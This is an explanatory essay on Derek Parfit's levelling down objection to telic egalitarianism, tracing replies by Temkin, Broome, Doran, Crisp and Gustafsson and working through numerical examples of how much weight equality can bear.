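# Parfit's Levelling Down Objection to Telic Egalitarianism

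## What is the levelling down objection?

The levelling down objection is an argument against the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose that half the people in a population can see and the other half are blind, and that someone destroys the eyes of the sighted. The blind gain nothing from this, but everyone is now equally badly off, so the inequality is gone. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems bound to admit that the blinding made things better in at least one way. Critics find this unbelievable and conclude that inequality is not bad in itself.

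The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit named the argument and gave it its standard form in a lecture at the University of Kansas on 21 November 1991. The university published the lecture four years later as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995). In it, Parfit distinguished several views called egalitarianism and asked which of them the argument applies to. These distinctions matter because a loosely stated version of the objection does not count against the view it is meant to challenge. Parfit later shortened the lecture for the journal *Ratio* as *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997).

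### The set-up

In what Parfit calls the ethics of distribution, we compare possible outcomes that contain the same people. We suppose that we know how well off each person would be in each outcome, and ask which outcome would be better, or which we ought to bring about. Parfit's opening example comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Parfit puts the children's levels of well-being at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Utilitarians, who care only about the sum of benefits, would choose the suburb because its total is 34 rather than 30. Nagel thought that choosing the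 city would be an egalitarian decision.

Each unit in these figures stands for a roughly equal benefit, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains about as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The units therefore cannot be equal amounts of money or other resources, because the same sum usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, and a utilitarian would already favour the poor person for that reason. The benefits need not be happiness, and may instead be better health, a longer life or more education. Parfit does not believe that well-being comes in exact quantities, even in principle, and he uses the figures only to show whether some people are much or slightly better off than others.

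Parfit also assumes that nobody in his cases deserves to be better off than anyone else, and that nobody has a prior claim to the goods being distributed. The second assumption sets aside the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's complaint that most goods already belong to particular people and are not available for others to distribute.

Both stipulations sharpen the levelling down objection. If nobody has a special claim to their advantages, a critic cannot say that levelling down is bad because the better off lose what was rightfully theirs. And because the figures measure how well off people are, "no benefit to anyone" strictly means that nobody becomes better off. If the blind felt less isolated once everybody else was blind too, their lives would have improved, and the example would no longer be one of levelling down. Larry Temkin, who defends egalitarianism, accepts these terms in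 *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He notes that blinding the sighted could conceivably help the blind, but that the hard case for egalitarians is the one in which the sighted lose and nobody gains.

### Which egalitarians?

Most people believe in some kind of equality, such as equality before the law. Parfit is concerned only with whether people are equally well off, and he identifies two quite different reasons for wanting them to be.

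Telic egalitarians ("telic" is short for "teleological") accept what Parfit calls the Principle of Equality, which holds that it is bad in itself when some people are worse off than others. Many add "through no fault or choice of theirs". Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, explains this condition by treating equality as part of fairness. On his view, undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair, and deserved inequality, if there is any, is not bad at all.

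Deontic egalitarians believe that we should sometimes aim for equality, but for some moral reason other than making the outcome better. The reason is usually a kind of justice that compares how people are treated. If some people receive certain goods, fairness may require that everyone receive them. This view differs most clearly from the telic view when nobody caused an inequality and nobody can remove it, as when some people are born healthier or more talented than others. On the deontic view, as Parfit describes it, injustice necessarily involves wrongdoing, so such inequalities are not unjust and, apart from any bad effects, there is nothing to regret about them. Many telic egalitarians still think such inequalities are bad.

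Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, which gives equality intrinsic value. They must therefore think inequality bad even when it has no bad effects, as between two peoples who do not know of each other's existence. Inequality can also cause conflict or envy, damage people's self-respect, or put some people in the power of others. Someone who objects to it only on those grounds gives equality instrumental value, that is, value as a means. The two kinds of value are easy to confuse. Nagel offered two arguments for the intrinsic value of equality, one about the self-respect of the worse off and one about fraternal relations within a society, and Parfit replies that both concern equality's effects. The levelling down objection does not apply to instrumental egalitarians, because they can say that equality has no value when it has no good effects.

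A pure egalitarian would care about equality and nothing else. This is hard to believe, since the Principle of Equality gives no reason to prefer a community in which everyone flourishes to one in which everyone is equally wretched. To explain that preference one needs something like the Principle of Utility, that it is in itself better if people are better off. Pluralist egalitarians hold both principles and weigh them against each other. Parfit illustrates the difference with three outcomes:

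| Outcome | Average level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Half at 199, half at 200 | 199.5 | 1 |
| Half at 101, half at 200 | 150.5 | 99 |

Egalitarians and utilitarians rank these three outcomes differently: (1) everyone at 150, (2) half at 199 and half at 200, and (3) half at 101 and half at 200. Pure egalitarians think (1) is best, while utilitarians think it is worst because its average is lowest. Most pluralists rank it in the middle. They think (2) is better because it has much more well-being and a gap of only one unit, and (3) is worse because its average is only slightly higher and the gap is 99. They have no formula for such judgements, and may find it hard to compare everyone at 150 with half at 200 and half at any level between about 120 and 150.

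If half of a population is at 199 and half at 200, bringing everyone down to 150 takes 49 or 50 units from each person to remove a gap of one unit. A pluralist will call this much worse all things considered, but must still call it better in one respect, because it is more equal. Critics who press the levelling down objection deny that it is better even in that one respect.

### The argument in steps

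Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. If inequality is in itself bad, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. Levelling down makes an inequality disappear.
4. So levelling down is in one way a change for the better, even though it is worse for some people and better for no one.
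5. But that is unbelievable: nothing about levelling down is a change for the better.
6. So inequality is not in itself bad.

The argument relies on the phrase "however it comes about" to get from an attractive principle to an ugly case. Parfit includes the phrase because he holds that if a state of affairs is bad in itself, its history is irrelevant, and he evidently thinks the same of the way it ends. A telic egalitarian can dispute that inference, or can accept that levelling down is in one way an improvement and deny that this is so hard to believe. Giving equality less weight does not help, because even someone who thinks it matters very slightly is committed to saying that levelling down is "in one way better".

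Temkin calls the reverse of this argument the Raising Up Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making some people better off without making anyone else worse off makes the outcome worse in one respect when it creates inequality. Critics find this at least as hard to believe as the claim that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect.

### The eyes and the disaster

Two of Parfit's examples involve eyes, and only one is a case of levelling down. The other involves transplants. On the widest version of the telic view, it is bad that some people can see while others are blind, so we would have a moral reason to transplant single eyes from sighted people into blind ones. That may seem horrific. Parfit asks us to suppose that, after some genetic change, all children are born as twins, one of whom is always blind, and that surgeons transplant one eye from the sighted twin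 to the other after every birth. The babies cannot consent, so the redistribution is forcible, but Parfit is still inclined to think the policy would be justified.

Someone who believes that people have a right to keep their own organs will disagree with Parfit about the eye transplants, but need not reject the telic view, since a pluralist can let such a right outweigh equality. The telic egalitarian only has to hold that it would be in one way better if everyone had one eye than if half had two and half had none. Parfit calls this clearly true because it would be much better for the people who would otherwise be blind, and a utilitarian could give the same reason. The transplants are therefore no objection to telic egalitarianism, but they do not particularly support the value of equality either.

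On the telic view, destroying the eyes of the sighted instead of giving them to the blind would also be in one way better, even though it would be in no way better for the blind. Parfit says in the lecture that we may find this impossible to believe, and in the shorter version that one can plausibly regard such implications as "monstrous, or absurd".

An egalitarian cannot avoid the objection by limiting the view to inequality in resources, such as wealth. This restriction would exclude eyesight, and Parfit reports Nozick's doubt that anyone can justify it: if natural inequality is bad in itself, why is the inequality between the sighted and the blind not bad? But even if the restriction is justified, the objection still applies. If the better off lost all their extra resources in a natural disaster, in a way that benefited no one, inequality in resources would disappear, so an egalitarian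 about resources would have to welcome the loss in one respect.

The disaster also isolates the question better than the blinding example does, because nobody acts and there is only the outcome to judge. Blinding people is a terrible thing to do, and some of our horror may be a response to the act. Temkin describes a reply along these lines. An egalitarian could hold that universal blindness would be better in respect of equality, but that a strict prohibition on harming the innocent leaves us no reason at all to bring it about. That reply doesn't apply to the disaster. Parfit found the implication about the disaster "almost as implausible" as the one about blinding. The "almost" seems right, and the absence of a wrongdoer may partly explain why the disaster is less shocking.

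### What the critic has to claim

Parfit insists that to contradict a pluralist telic egalitarian, who values well-being as well as equality, a critic must claim that equality produced by levelling down is not good in any respect. For example, the critic must deny that a disaster which leaves everyone equally badly off is good in any respect. The claims that it would be wrong to blind the sighted, and that a world in which everyone is blind would be worse than one in which half can see, refute only pure egalitarianism. Pluralists can accept both, since they can say that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality.

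Some egalitarians use the same distinction to defend their view. Moderates, as Parfit calls them, believe that levelling down always makes the outcome worse all things considered, and some of them suggest that a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) rejects this suggestion because a moral theory also makes claims about which facts make outcomes better or worse, and we should reject theories that make implausible claims of that kind. He is surely right. Someone who thought a murder was in one way better because it happened on a Tuesday would hold a bad theory, even if they firmly condemned murder overall.

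Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they do not believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they need not see any improvement when it disappears. They can say that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when this benefits the worse off, or that the worse off have a claim on us to raise them to the level of others but no claim to have the others brought down.

### Precursors, and Parfit's verdict

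Parfit named the objection, but others had used it before him. Temkin remarks that anti-egalitarians had long relied on it, and dates his own first discussion of the topic to drafts of his 1983 doctoral dissertation. Parfit's notes refer to Temkin's book *Inequality* (1993) and to chapter 9 of Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz's argument is somewhat different, because it relies on a general thesis about value, whereas Parfit appeals to particular cases. In Alexander Pruss's (2008) summary, Raz argues that equality can have intrinsic value only if it can benefit people, and that equality in itself benefits nobody. His thesis is close to what Temkin calls the Slogan (that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is so for someone).

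Nozick's part in the history is less clear. Parfit cites *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on the transfer of eyes, and notes that Nozick's target there was John Rawls's Difference Principle (which favours the worst-off group), not the Principle of Equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a different page of Nozick's book, alongside Raz and Temkin, for levelling down itself.

The charge is much older as a political accusation. Malcolm Bull, in *Levelling Out*, traces it to the French Revolution and Babeuf's Conspiracy of Equals, one of whose members, Maréchal, was willing to let the arts perish if real equality survived. Proudhon complained that Babeuf's programme reduced all citizens to the lowest level, and Marx thought it was driven by a mere desire to level down. A pluralist egalitarian could agree with these complaints, since one can think the levellers would have destroyed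 far too much and still see something good in the equality they wanted.

Parfit thought the objection had "great force" but was not decisive. He said so in both the lecture and the shorter version, and he had not changed his mind by 2012, when he credited the objection with "considerable force". He did change the example to one in which everyone becomes much worse off, but the better off suffer greater misfortunes, so that all end up equally badly off. For instance, some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind.

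The change addresses a possible reply to the original cases, where the worse off stay as they were. An egalitarian might say that their lives improve a little simply because nobody is above them any longer. Parfit thinks this reply rests on a mistaken view of well-being, but the new example works even if he is wrong about that, because the partly blind lose the sight they had, whatever they gain by no longer being worse off than others. The telic view still implies that the outcome is in one way better, and Parfit allows that this claim is not absurd.

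## Can an outcome be worse in any way if it is worse for no one?

Critics often press the levelling down objection by asking how a world in which everyone is blind could be better in any respect if it is better for no one. Temkin believes that much of the objection's force comes from the principle behind this question, which he calls the Slogan. It holds that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone, or better unless it is better for someone. If the Slogan is true, a gain in equality cannot improve an outcome without benefiting someone, so equality has no value of its own. Temkin thinks that if the Slogan is false, critics have little principled reason to deny that undeserved inequality is unfair, and to that extent bad.

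Parfit calls nearly the same principle the Person-affecting Claim, and mentions two ways people might come to hold it. We can easily see how an outcome could be worse for particular people, but it can seem puzzling what it means for an outcome to be simply worse, so some philosophers try to explain "worse" in terms of "worse for people". Others might reach the claim from contractualism, which, roughly, explains right and wrong by what people can justify to one another.

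According to Temkin, many other arguments rely on the Slogan, usually as an unstated assumption. Economists call a situation inefficient if someone could gain without anyone else losing, and many people think it irrational to pass up such a gain. In Nozick's best-known example, basketball fans each choose to give twenty-five cents to the player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes rich. Nozick asks what complaint third parties could have when their own shares have not changed. If we add, as Temkin suggests, that Chamberlain's wealth drives up the price of housing, food and medical care, the example is much less convincing. This suggests that we had been assuming nobody was worse off.

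Temkin also recalls a Princeton seminar in which Parfit drew two populations on the board. The second differed from the first only by an extra group of people, whose lives were worth living and who affected no one else. Several students said the second was worse because it contained inequality. Parfit asked how it could be worse if it was worse for no one, and Temkin found the question crushing. Temkin later decided that he had been "in the Slogan's grip", although Parfit denied having appealed to it.

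### The reading the objection needs

The Slogan could be a claim only about whether one outcome is better or worse than another overall. It would then count against the people Parfit calls Strong Egalitarians, who think that inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when it is worse for no one. It would not count against pluralists, who need only say that levelling down is better in one respect. To refute pluralists, the critic needs the stronger claim that one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another *in any respect* unless there is someone for whom it is worse (or better) in some respect. Temkin interprets the Slogan this way.

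Adler, in *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology*, separates the same two principles and notes that anyone who rejects the one about overall verdicts must also reject the one about respects, because an outcome that is better all things considered must be better in some respect. The principle about respects, which is the strong reading, is therefore easier to refute. Temkin needs only one outcome that is worse in some respect but worse for nobody in any respect.

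### Different choices, different children

Temkin's first counterexample adapts what Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. A generation must choose between two policies. If they "live for today", they have children at once and use up natural resources. They will be better off than they are now, but their children will fare less well. If they "take care of tomorrow", they wait a few years before having children and conserve resources. They will be slightly worse off than now, and their children will fare as well as they do. Most people think they should take care of tomorrow.

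The two policies produce different children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split second's delay in conception would very probably bring a different sperm cell to the egg, and so create a different person. If the parents live for today, they gain and nobody seems to be worse off. Their children would not have existed under the other policy, and the children they would have had later never exist, so (Temkin assumes) no one has harmed them. The Slogan therefore implies that living for today is in no respect worse, which Temkin thinks is plainly wrong. He admits that the case works only if the parents lose nothing, which is unlikely in real life because parents usually care how their children fare.

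Parfit later gave a simpler case in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live to forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most of us think not waiting would be worse, but it would not be worse for the child who lives to forty, whose life is likely to be well worth living.

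Many people conclude that the Slogan fails only where our choices determine who will exist. Critics of equality can accept this and keep the Slogan for cases like levelling down, which involve the same people throughout. Or they can replace it with a "wide" person-affecting principle, which compares how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. On a wide principle, the outcome in which Clare waits is better because the child she would then have would live longer. Temkin calls the original Slogan "narrow" because it compares how particular people fare in each outcome.

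Nils Holtug, whom Temkin counts among the advocates of wide principles, believes that the Slogan needs only a suitable modification to cope with non-identity. In *On the value of coming into existence*, Holtug (2001) argued that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, a claim he recognised as highly controversial but which could support such a modification. If it is true, waiting would be better for the child who would live to eighty. A revised Slogan that takes account of everyone who would exist in at least one of the outcomes can then allow that conceiving now is worse in some respect. Under this revised Slogan, levelling down would still not be better in any respect, since everyone exists both before and after and nobody gains.

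Temkin agrees that a wide principle can handle non-identity, and that someone could use one to defend the levelling down objection. His second counterexample therefore matters more, because it involves the same people in both outcomes.

### Saints and sinners

Temkin compares two possible afterlives for the same saints and sinners. In the first, everyone fares as they deserve, given how they lived on earth. In the second, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Temkin draws columns instead of giving numbers, but we could say that the saints are at 8 in both afterlives, while the sinners are at 2 in the first and 10 in the second.

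Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, so the Slogan implies that it is in no respect worse, and Temkin says it would even be better. Yet what he calls proportional justice requires a proportion between doing well and faring well, and many people would think it bad in some way if the most evil mass murderers fared better than the most benign saints. A wide person-affecting principle cannot explain this judgement either, because it too considers only how well people fare.

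A defender of the Slogan might reject proportional justice or treat it as another exception. But if the Slogan has exceptions, a critic of egalitarianism has to show, without appealing to the Slogan, that equality is not one of them. The defender's remaining option is to insist that the second afterlife is worse for someone.

John Broome took this last option in *Weighing Goods* (1991) while defending what he calls the principle of personal good. Under this principle, two alternatives are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one is better than the other if it is at least as good for everyone and definitely better for someone. Broome agreed that the change might be bad, but said it would then be bad for the saints. They deserve to do better than the sinners, so when they do worse they suffer an injustice, and suffering an injustice is bad for you.

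Temkin was not convinced. The saints may be unaware of the sinners, who live in another and even better heaven, or they may know about the sinners and be pleased for them. Either way, it is hard to see how the saints' own lives have become worse.

Temkin then supposes that injustice does harm the saints, but changes the example so that they still gain from the move. For example, the saints end up at 9, after subtracting that harm, and the sinners at 12. On Broome's principle of personal good, the second afterlife is now better. Temkin still thinks it is worse, because the sinners do better than the saints. This will not persuade someone who accepts the principle. As Temkin anticipates, Broome could reply that the saints' figure already includes the injustice, so Temkin is counting it twice. They disagree about whether it is harder to give up the principle or the judgment that the second afterlife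 is worse.

A version with no saints, which Temkin credits to an unpublished paper by Parfit, avoids that stalemate. There are only sinners, and they fare better than they would have deserved to if they had been saints. If this is unjust, and if injustice must be bad for someone, it must be bad for the sinners, which is absurd. Broome accepted that the sinners are not worse off, but denied that there is any injustice. On his view, retributive justice determines only how people should fare relative to one another, so it requires sinners to be worse off than saints but does not determine how well off either group should be.

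Temkin replies that justice has both a relative and an absolute part. If it were purely relative, it would give us no reason to prefer a world where decent people do well and vicious thugs do badly to one where everyone's life is wretched, as long as the decent kept the same proportionate lead. It also would not explain the belief that punishment must not be excessive. His reply does not require a harsh theory of punishment. He suggests that even humane people who doubt that anyone deserves to suffer may think that evil people should not lead blissful lives. That seems enough, since he needs only one respect in which the outcome is worse.

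### Is inequality bad for the worse off?

Broome's reply would be of little use to a critic of equality even if it succeeded. If an injustice is bad for the people who suffer it, an egalitarian can say the same about unfair inequality. Levelling down would then benefit the worse off in one way, and the Slogan would no longer rule out that it is an improvement. Temkin notes that Broome's broad conception of well-being has this result. A critic who uses the Slogan against telic egalitarianism must therefore deny that being worse off than others is in itself bad for anyone.

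Parfit denies that inequality is in itself bad for the people who are worse off. He thinks we get confused because we ask whether it is bad for me that I am worse off than other people, which makes us imagine my being better off. He thinks we should instead ask whether it is bad for me that other people, of whom I know nothing, are better off. On any plausible theory of what is in people's interests, he says, it would not be better for me if they had never existed or were as badly off as I am. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and says in a note that Broome's contrary view would need further discussion. But it is hard to disagree with him, because my life does not improve if people on an undiscovered continent lose everything they have. Temkin takes the same view of the unaware saints, and holds that inequality makes the outcome worse without making anyone's life worse.

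### What the theories of well-being allow

Temkin also asks whether any theory of self-interest, that is, any theory about what is good or bad for someone, gives us a reason to accept the Slogan. He distinguishes these theories from theories about what makes outcomes good or bad. The Slogan links the two, because it implies that nothing can make an outcome better or worse unless it makes someone's life better or worse. Temkin considers three theories of self-interest.

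According to the classical utilitarians' mental state theory, only conscious states are good or bad in themselves. Some people find this plausible as an account of self-interest but not as an account of outcomes. They may agree that nothing is good for you unless it affects your experience, but still think that justice or freedom makes the world better. Anyone who holds both views rejects the Slogan. Someone who combines the mental state theory of self-interest with the Slogan can press the Levelling Down Objection against equality, but must also deny that justice, freedom or autonomy has any value beyond its effects on how people feel.

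Desire-fulfilment theories hold that things are good for us because we want them. An unrestricted version counts all our desires, including those about strangers. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, wanting him to recover, and then forgetting about him. Much later the stranger is cured. The unrestricted theory implies, implausibly, that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. A restricted version counts only desires about one's own life. But suppose Jean strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and wants some sun-tan oil much less, and Liz could satisfy either desire just as easily. Most of us would think it better, other things equal, for Liz to see to the graves. So it seems that an outcome can be better in a way that the restricted theory does not count as good for Jean.

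Temkin adds that any plausible desire theory must count the desires tied to a person's deepest commitments. Some people are deeply committed to equality, so inequality frustrates their desires and is worse for them. The Slogan would then allow inequality to be bad wherever such people live. A critic could reply by stipulating a population with no egalitarians.

According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whatever they feel or want. If equality is on the list, inequality is bad for people, and the Slogan does not count against egalitarianism. A critic who leaves equality off the list has to say why, and Temkin thinks that simply assuming it doesn't belong there begs the question. He concludes that a broad enough list saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth".

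This argument works well against people who treat the Slogan as too obvious to need a defence. But someone could still hold that most of the ideals we care about are good for people and that equality is not. Ramsay (2005) takes roughly this view in *Teleological Egalitarianism vs. the Slogan*, arguing that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights in person-affecting terms, but not equality of outcome. It is easy to believe that a person who loses her freedom is worse off even if she never notices. Parfit's question about unknown people suggests why equality is different.

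Ramsay also argues that the Slogan lets us weigh or rank people's gains and losses in different ways, so it can accommodate both desert and the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. (Ingmar Persson has argued that this last view violates the person-affecting idea too.) Desert is harder to accommodate. Giving a sinner's gains little or no weight can explain why the second afterlife is hardly better than the first, but not how it could be worse, since the Slogan rules that out whenever nobody loses. Someone who thinks undeserved bliss is positively bad must still give up the Slogan or follow Broome.

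### Doing without the Slogan

In his 2003 article, Temkin gives a more general reply to person-affecting principles, including wide ones. He takes their advocates to believe that only sentient individuals are proper objects of moral concern, and that only individual well-being matters in judging outcomes. He is willing to grant the first belief but denies that the second follows. People, he argues, are also a source of moral concerns. They can act freely, be loyal to one another and deserve things, and these capacities give rise to values such as friendship, knowledge and justice, whose value, in his view, does not lie only in making lives go better.

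The philosopher Roger Crisp tried to let desert count in judging outcomes without letting equality count too. His "welfarist restriction" applies only where the same people exist in both outcomes. A feature that leaves anyone undeservedly worse off then cannot count in an outcome's favour, except so far as it makes someone else better off, and not undeservedly. The restriction prevents equality from counting in favour of levelling down, and the saints and sinners case does not refute it. Temkin objects that Crisp has fitted the principle to the known counterexamples. One can see why somebody might believe in no impersonal values, or in many, but why exactly one? If the restriction can make an exception for desert, it could make another for comparative unfairness, which would let equality count again.

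*Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (Doran 2001) gives a reason for treating the two differently. Brett Doran assumes that the Slogan is false and looks for another basis for the objection. He proposes a Principle of Person-Relevance, on which a value can matter even if it benefits nobody, as long as it arises from what people wilfully do. Desert meets this condition because people come to deserve things through their behaviour. Virtue meets it because the kind of behaviour determines whether the value is positive or negative. Autonomy meets it because the value lies in acting wilfully, and promise-keeping does because the person who promises creates the claim.

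Equality fails this test. Egalitarians hold that an unequal distribution is unfair even when we consider only how people's shares compare. Dennis McKerlie defended equality by arguing that inequality violates a moral claim of the worse-off person, which he compared to the claim that a promise creates. Doran replies that someone's act creates the claim to have a promise kept, while nothing comparable creates a claim to an equal share.

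Temkin lists Doran with the advocates of wide person-affecting principles, but Doran's principle is designed to include proportional justice, so the complaint that such principles exclude it does not apply to him. A better reply would be that his principle assumes what is in dispute. Telic egalitarians object to inequalities that people did *not* bring about by their own choices, such as being born blind, and a principle that allows for impersonal value only where people have acted rules out their complaint from the start. Doran accepts that his principle may have less initial appeal than the Slogan, but he recommends it partly because it would explain why people who reject the Slogan still find the levelling down objection powerful.

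### Parfit on retribution

Parfit thought Temkin's best example was the saints and sinners, in which murderers fare better than saints. But he removed the saints, because comparing two groups comes too close to asking whether inequality is bad. He asked instead whether it is bad that the murderers fare as well as they do. Suppose that nobody can catch them, so no one does wrong by leaving them unpunished, and that punishing them would do no one any good. Someone who believes in retribution will still think it bad that they escape punishment. If that is right, something can be bad although it is bad for no one, and inequality might be another example.

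Parfit rejected retribution, but he thought the comparison useful even for people who agree with him. Suppose someone thinks that Hitler's suffering for his crimes would have made things better, even if nobody else had ever known about it. Parfit thought it might seem inadequate to reply only that this would not have been better for Hitler. His own objection was that we could deserve to suffer only if we were responsible for our own characters, in a way that seemed to him to make no sense. If we came to believe that such responsibility was possible, we could no longer dismiss retribution merely by saying that it benefits nobody. He then asked why that remark should be enough to dismiss equality.

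A utilitarian could reply that anyone's pointless suffering, even Hitler's, is bad because it hurts the sufferer and helps no one. But many critics of equality are not utilitarians, and the comparison is awkward for them. Parfit concluded that the Person-affecting Claim has less force than the levelling down objection and cannot strengthen it.

### An intuition or a denial?

Temkin says he does not understand people who reject the Slogan and still find the objection crushing. Egalitarians claim that equality is valuable even when it is good for no one. Their critics deny this, but Temkin replies that "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument".

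This is too quick, because Temkin's own case against the Slogan depends on judgements about examples, above all the judgement that it is in some way bad if murderers fare better than saints. He does not derive this judgement from a deeper principle or think he has to. A critic can likewise treat levelling down as an example and judge that nothing about it is good. Temkin disagrees about that example, since he accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect.

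Critics can try to explain why he sees value there. Arneson (2014) suspects that the value of equality gets "a spurious plausibility" from true claims that resemble it, such as the claim that all persons have equal dignity and worth, which is not about how well off anyone should be. The intuition against levelling down can be questioned in the same way. *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox* argues that making some people worse off with no gain to anyone is an ordinary practice that morality could not do without. On that view, levelling down repels us because egalitarianism shows disrespect for the other values it would destroy, not because levelling down benefits nobody. Pluralists would want to dispute this explanation, since they give weight to those values and count their loss against levelling down.

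## Can someone who values equality for its own sake answer the objection?

Temkin accepts the implication that critics find unbelievable. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair that some people cannot see, through no fault of their own, while others can. He does not conclude that we should blind anyone, because he thinks equality matters but "is not all that matters".

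Others have accepted it too. Parfit quotes Christopher Ake, who thought that justice in a society means complete equality in everyone's overall level of benefits and burdens. Ake imagined someone who suddenly comes into good fortune, perhaps entirely by their own efforts, and asked whether it would be just to impose burdens on that person simply to restore equality. He said that, strictly speaking, it would be, but he thought other considerations would override this claim of justice.

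Temkin adds that other values, like equality, have terrible implications when pursued alone. Someone who cared only about justice would refuse to imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives, and someone who cared only about utility would torture an innocent person if this made enough other people very slightly better off. An unlimited freedom to act without government interference might leave the poorest without food or shelter. Nobody concludes that justice, utility and freedom are worthless. Temkin thinks the lesson is that we should be pluralists, and that critics of equality should draw the same lesson from levelling down.

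This is a good defence of pluralism, but it does not quite meet the objection. In each of Temkin's comparisons, we can easily see what the ideal contributes. Very small benefits are still good for the people who get them, even if they cannot justify torture, and there is some reason not to imprison an innocent man, however many lives imprisoning him would save. Critics of equality believe there is no reason at all to make everyone blind.

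Temkin's appeal to unfairness is more effective. If it is unfair that some people are blind while others can see, and if unfairness is bad, then making everyone blind removes something bad. A critic can reply that nothing is unfair unless somebody has acted wrongly, or can accept that the inequality is unfair but deny that this kind of unfairness is bad. Neither reply is absurd, but it is natural to think that people born blind have had unfair luck, and a critic who thinks so has to explain why that is not a bad thing about the world.

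### How much weight can equality have?

Even if levelling down is better in one respect, egalitarians must still decide whether it could be better overall. Parfit's Strong Egalitarians think it could. They accept that a large enough gain in well-being can outweigh a loss of equality, but they think inequality can make an outcome worse even when everyone is better off. Arrhenius and Stefansson, writing on population ethics, treat a weight on inequality as implausible if it has this kind of result. Moderates think levelling down is never better overall.

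Parfit notes that many people dismiss the moderate view as trivial. They assume that if equality is always outweighed when levelling down is the only way to achieve it, it can never affect our conclusions. Parfit replies that the view would be trivial only if moderates thought that any gain in well-being, however small, could outweigh any loss of equality, however great, and they need not think this. When an outcome is more unequal but worse for nobody, the extra inequality must come from benefits to the better off, so a great loss of equality requires a great gain in well-being. In Parfit's words, the gains and losses "roughly march in step". In other cases they do not, and the loss of equality can outweigh the gain in well-being.

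Parfit's example compares three outcomes for a population divided into halves, but two people are enough to illustrate it. In the first, both are at 100; in the second, one is at 100 and the other at 200; in the third, one is at 70 and the other at 200. Parfit uses no formula, but we can check his point by scoring each outcome as the total well-being minus *k* times the gap between the two people, where *k* represents how much equality matters.

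| Outcome | Total | Gap | Score if *k* = 0.25 | Score if *k* = 0.75 | Score if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100, 200 | 300 | 100 | 275 | 225 | 150 |
| 70, 200 | 270 | 130 | 237.5 | 172.5 | 75 |

Levelling (100, 200) down to (100, 100) removes 100 units of well-being and a gap of 100, so it is worse overall whenever *k* is below 1. The same is true of every case of levelling down between two people, because narrowing the gap by one unit always removes one unit of well-being. In a move from (100, 100) to (70, 200), by contrast, one person loses 30 and the other gains 100, so the total rises by only 70 while the gap grows by 130. That makes the outcome worse if *k* is above 70/130, or about 0.54.

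Anyone whose *k* lies between 0.54 and 1 is therefore a moderate who thinks levelling down makes things worse, but who also rejects (70, 200) in favour of (100, 100) because it is too unequal, despite its much larger total well-being. A utilitarian, whose *k* is zero, would prefer (70, 200). A strong egalitarian with a *k* of 1.5 would prefer (100, 100) even to (110, 200), where both people are better off but the score is only 175.

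### The trouble with large populations

The range between 0.54 and 1 applies only when there are two people. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* that in larger populations a pluralist may have to give equality almost no weight. The argument assumes that we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people, leaving out gaps that are the worse-off person's own fault. Temkin found this measure attractive in his 1993 book. He reasoned that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it is worse for two people to be in that position, and that if it is bad to be worse off than one person, it is worse to be worse off than two.

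Suppose that one person is at 2 and the other *n* − 1 people are at 1. Each of the others is one unit below the better-off person, so the gaps add up to *n* − 1. Levelling that person down to 1 removes all the inequality, and the only loss is one unit of that person's well-being. For levelling down to be worse overall, *k* must be below 1/(*n* − 1). With two people that limit is 1, as before, but with a million and one people it is one in a million. Since the population can be arbitrarily large, Gustafsson concludes that on this measure the weight of inequality must be zero or arbitrarily close to it.

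Someone could instead use the average gap between people, or the Gini coefficient, which divides the sum of the gaps by a figure that depends on the size of the population and its average well-being. Neither measure grows without limit as *n* increases, so Gustafsson's argument applies to neither. But using either means giving up Temkin's idea that each further undeserved gap adds its own amount of badness. If we average, a gap between two people matters less when the population is larger.

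That may be acceptable, since Temkin had already found another problem with adding up the gaps. A huge population with tiny gaps would have worse inequality than a small population with extreme ones, even if everyone in the huge population was better off than anyone in the small one. Gustaf Arrhenius responded with positive egalitarianism, which counts relations of equality as good and relations of inequality as bad. *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered* (Arrhenius and Mosquera 2022) develops the view further. Gustafsson points out that this view makes levelling down harder to resist, because bringing the fortunate person down also creates *n* − 1 new relations of equality. Capping how bad inequality can be does not help either, because however low the cap, one person's small gain would still have to outweigh the inequality it creates in a very large population.

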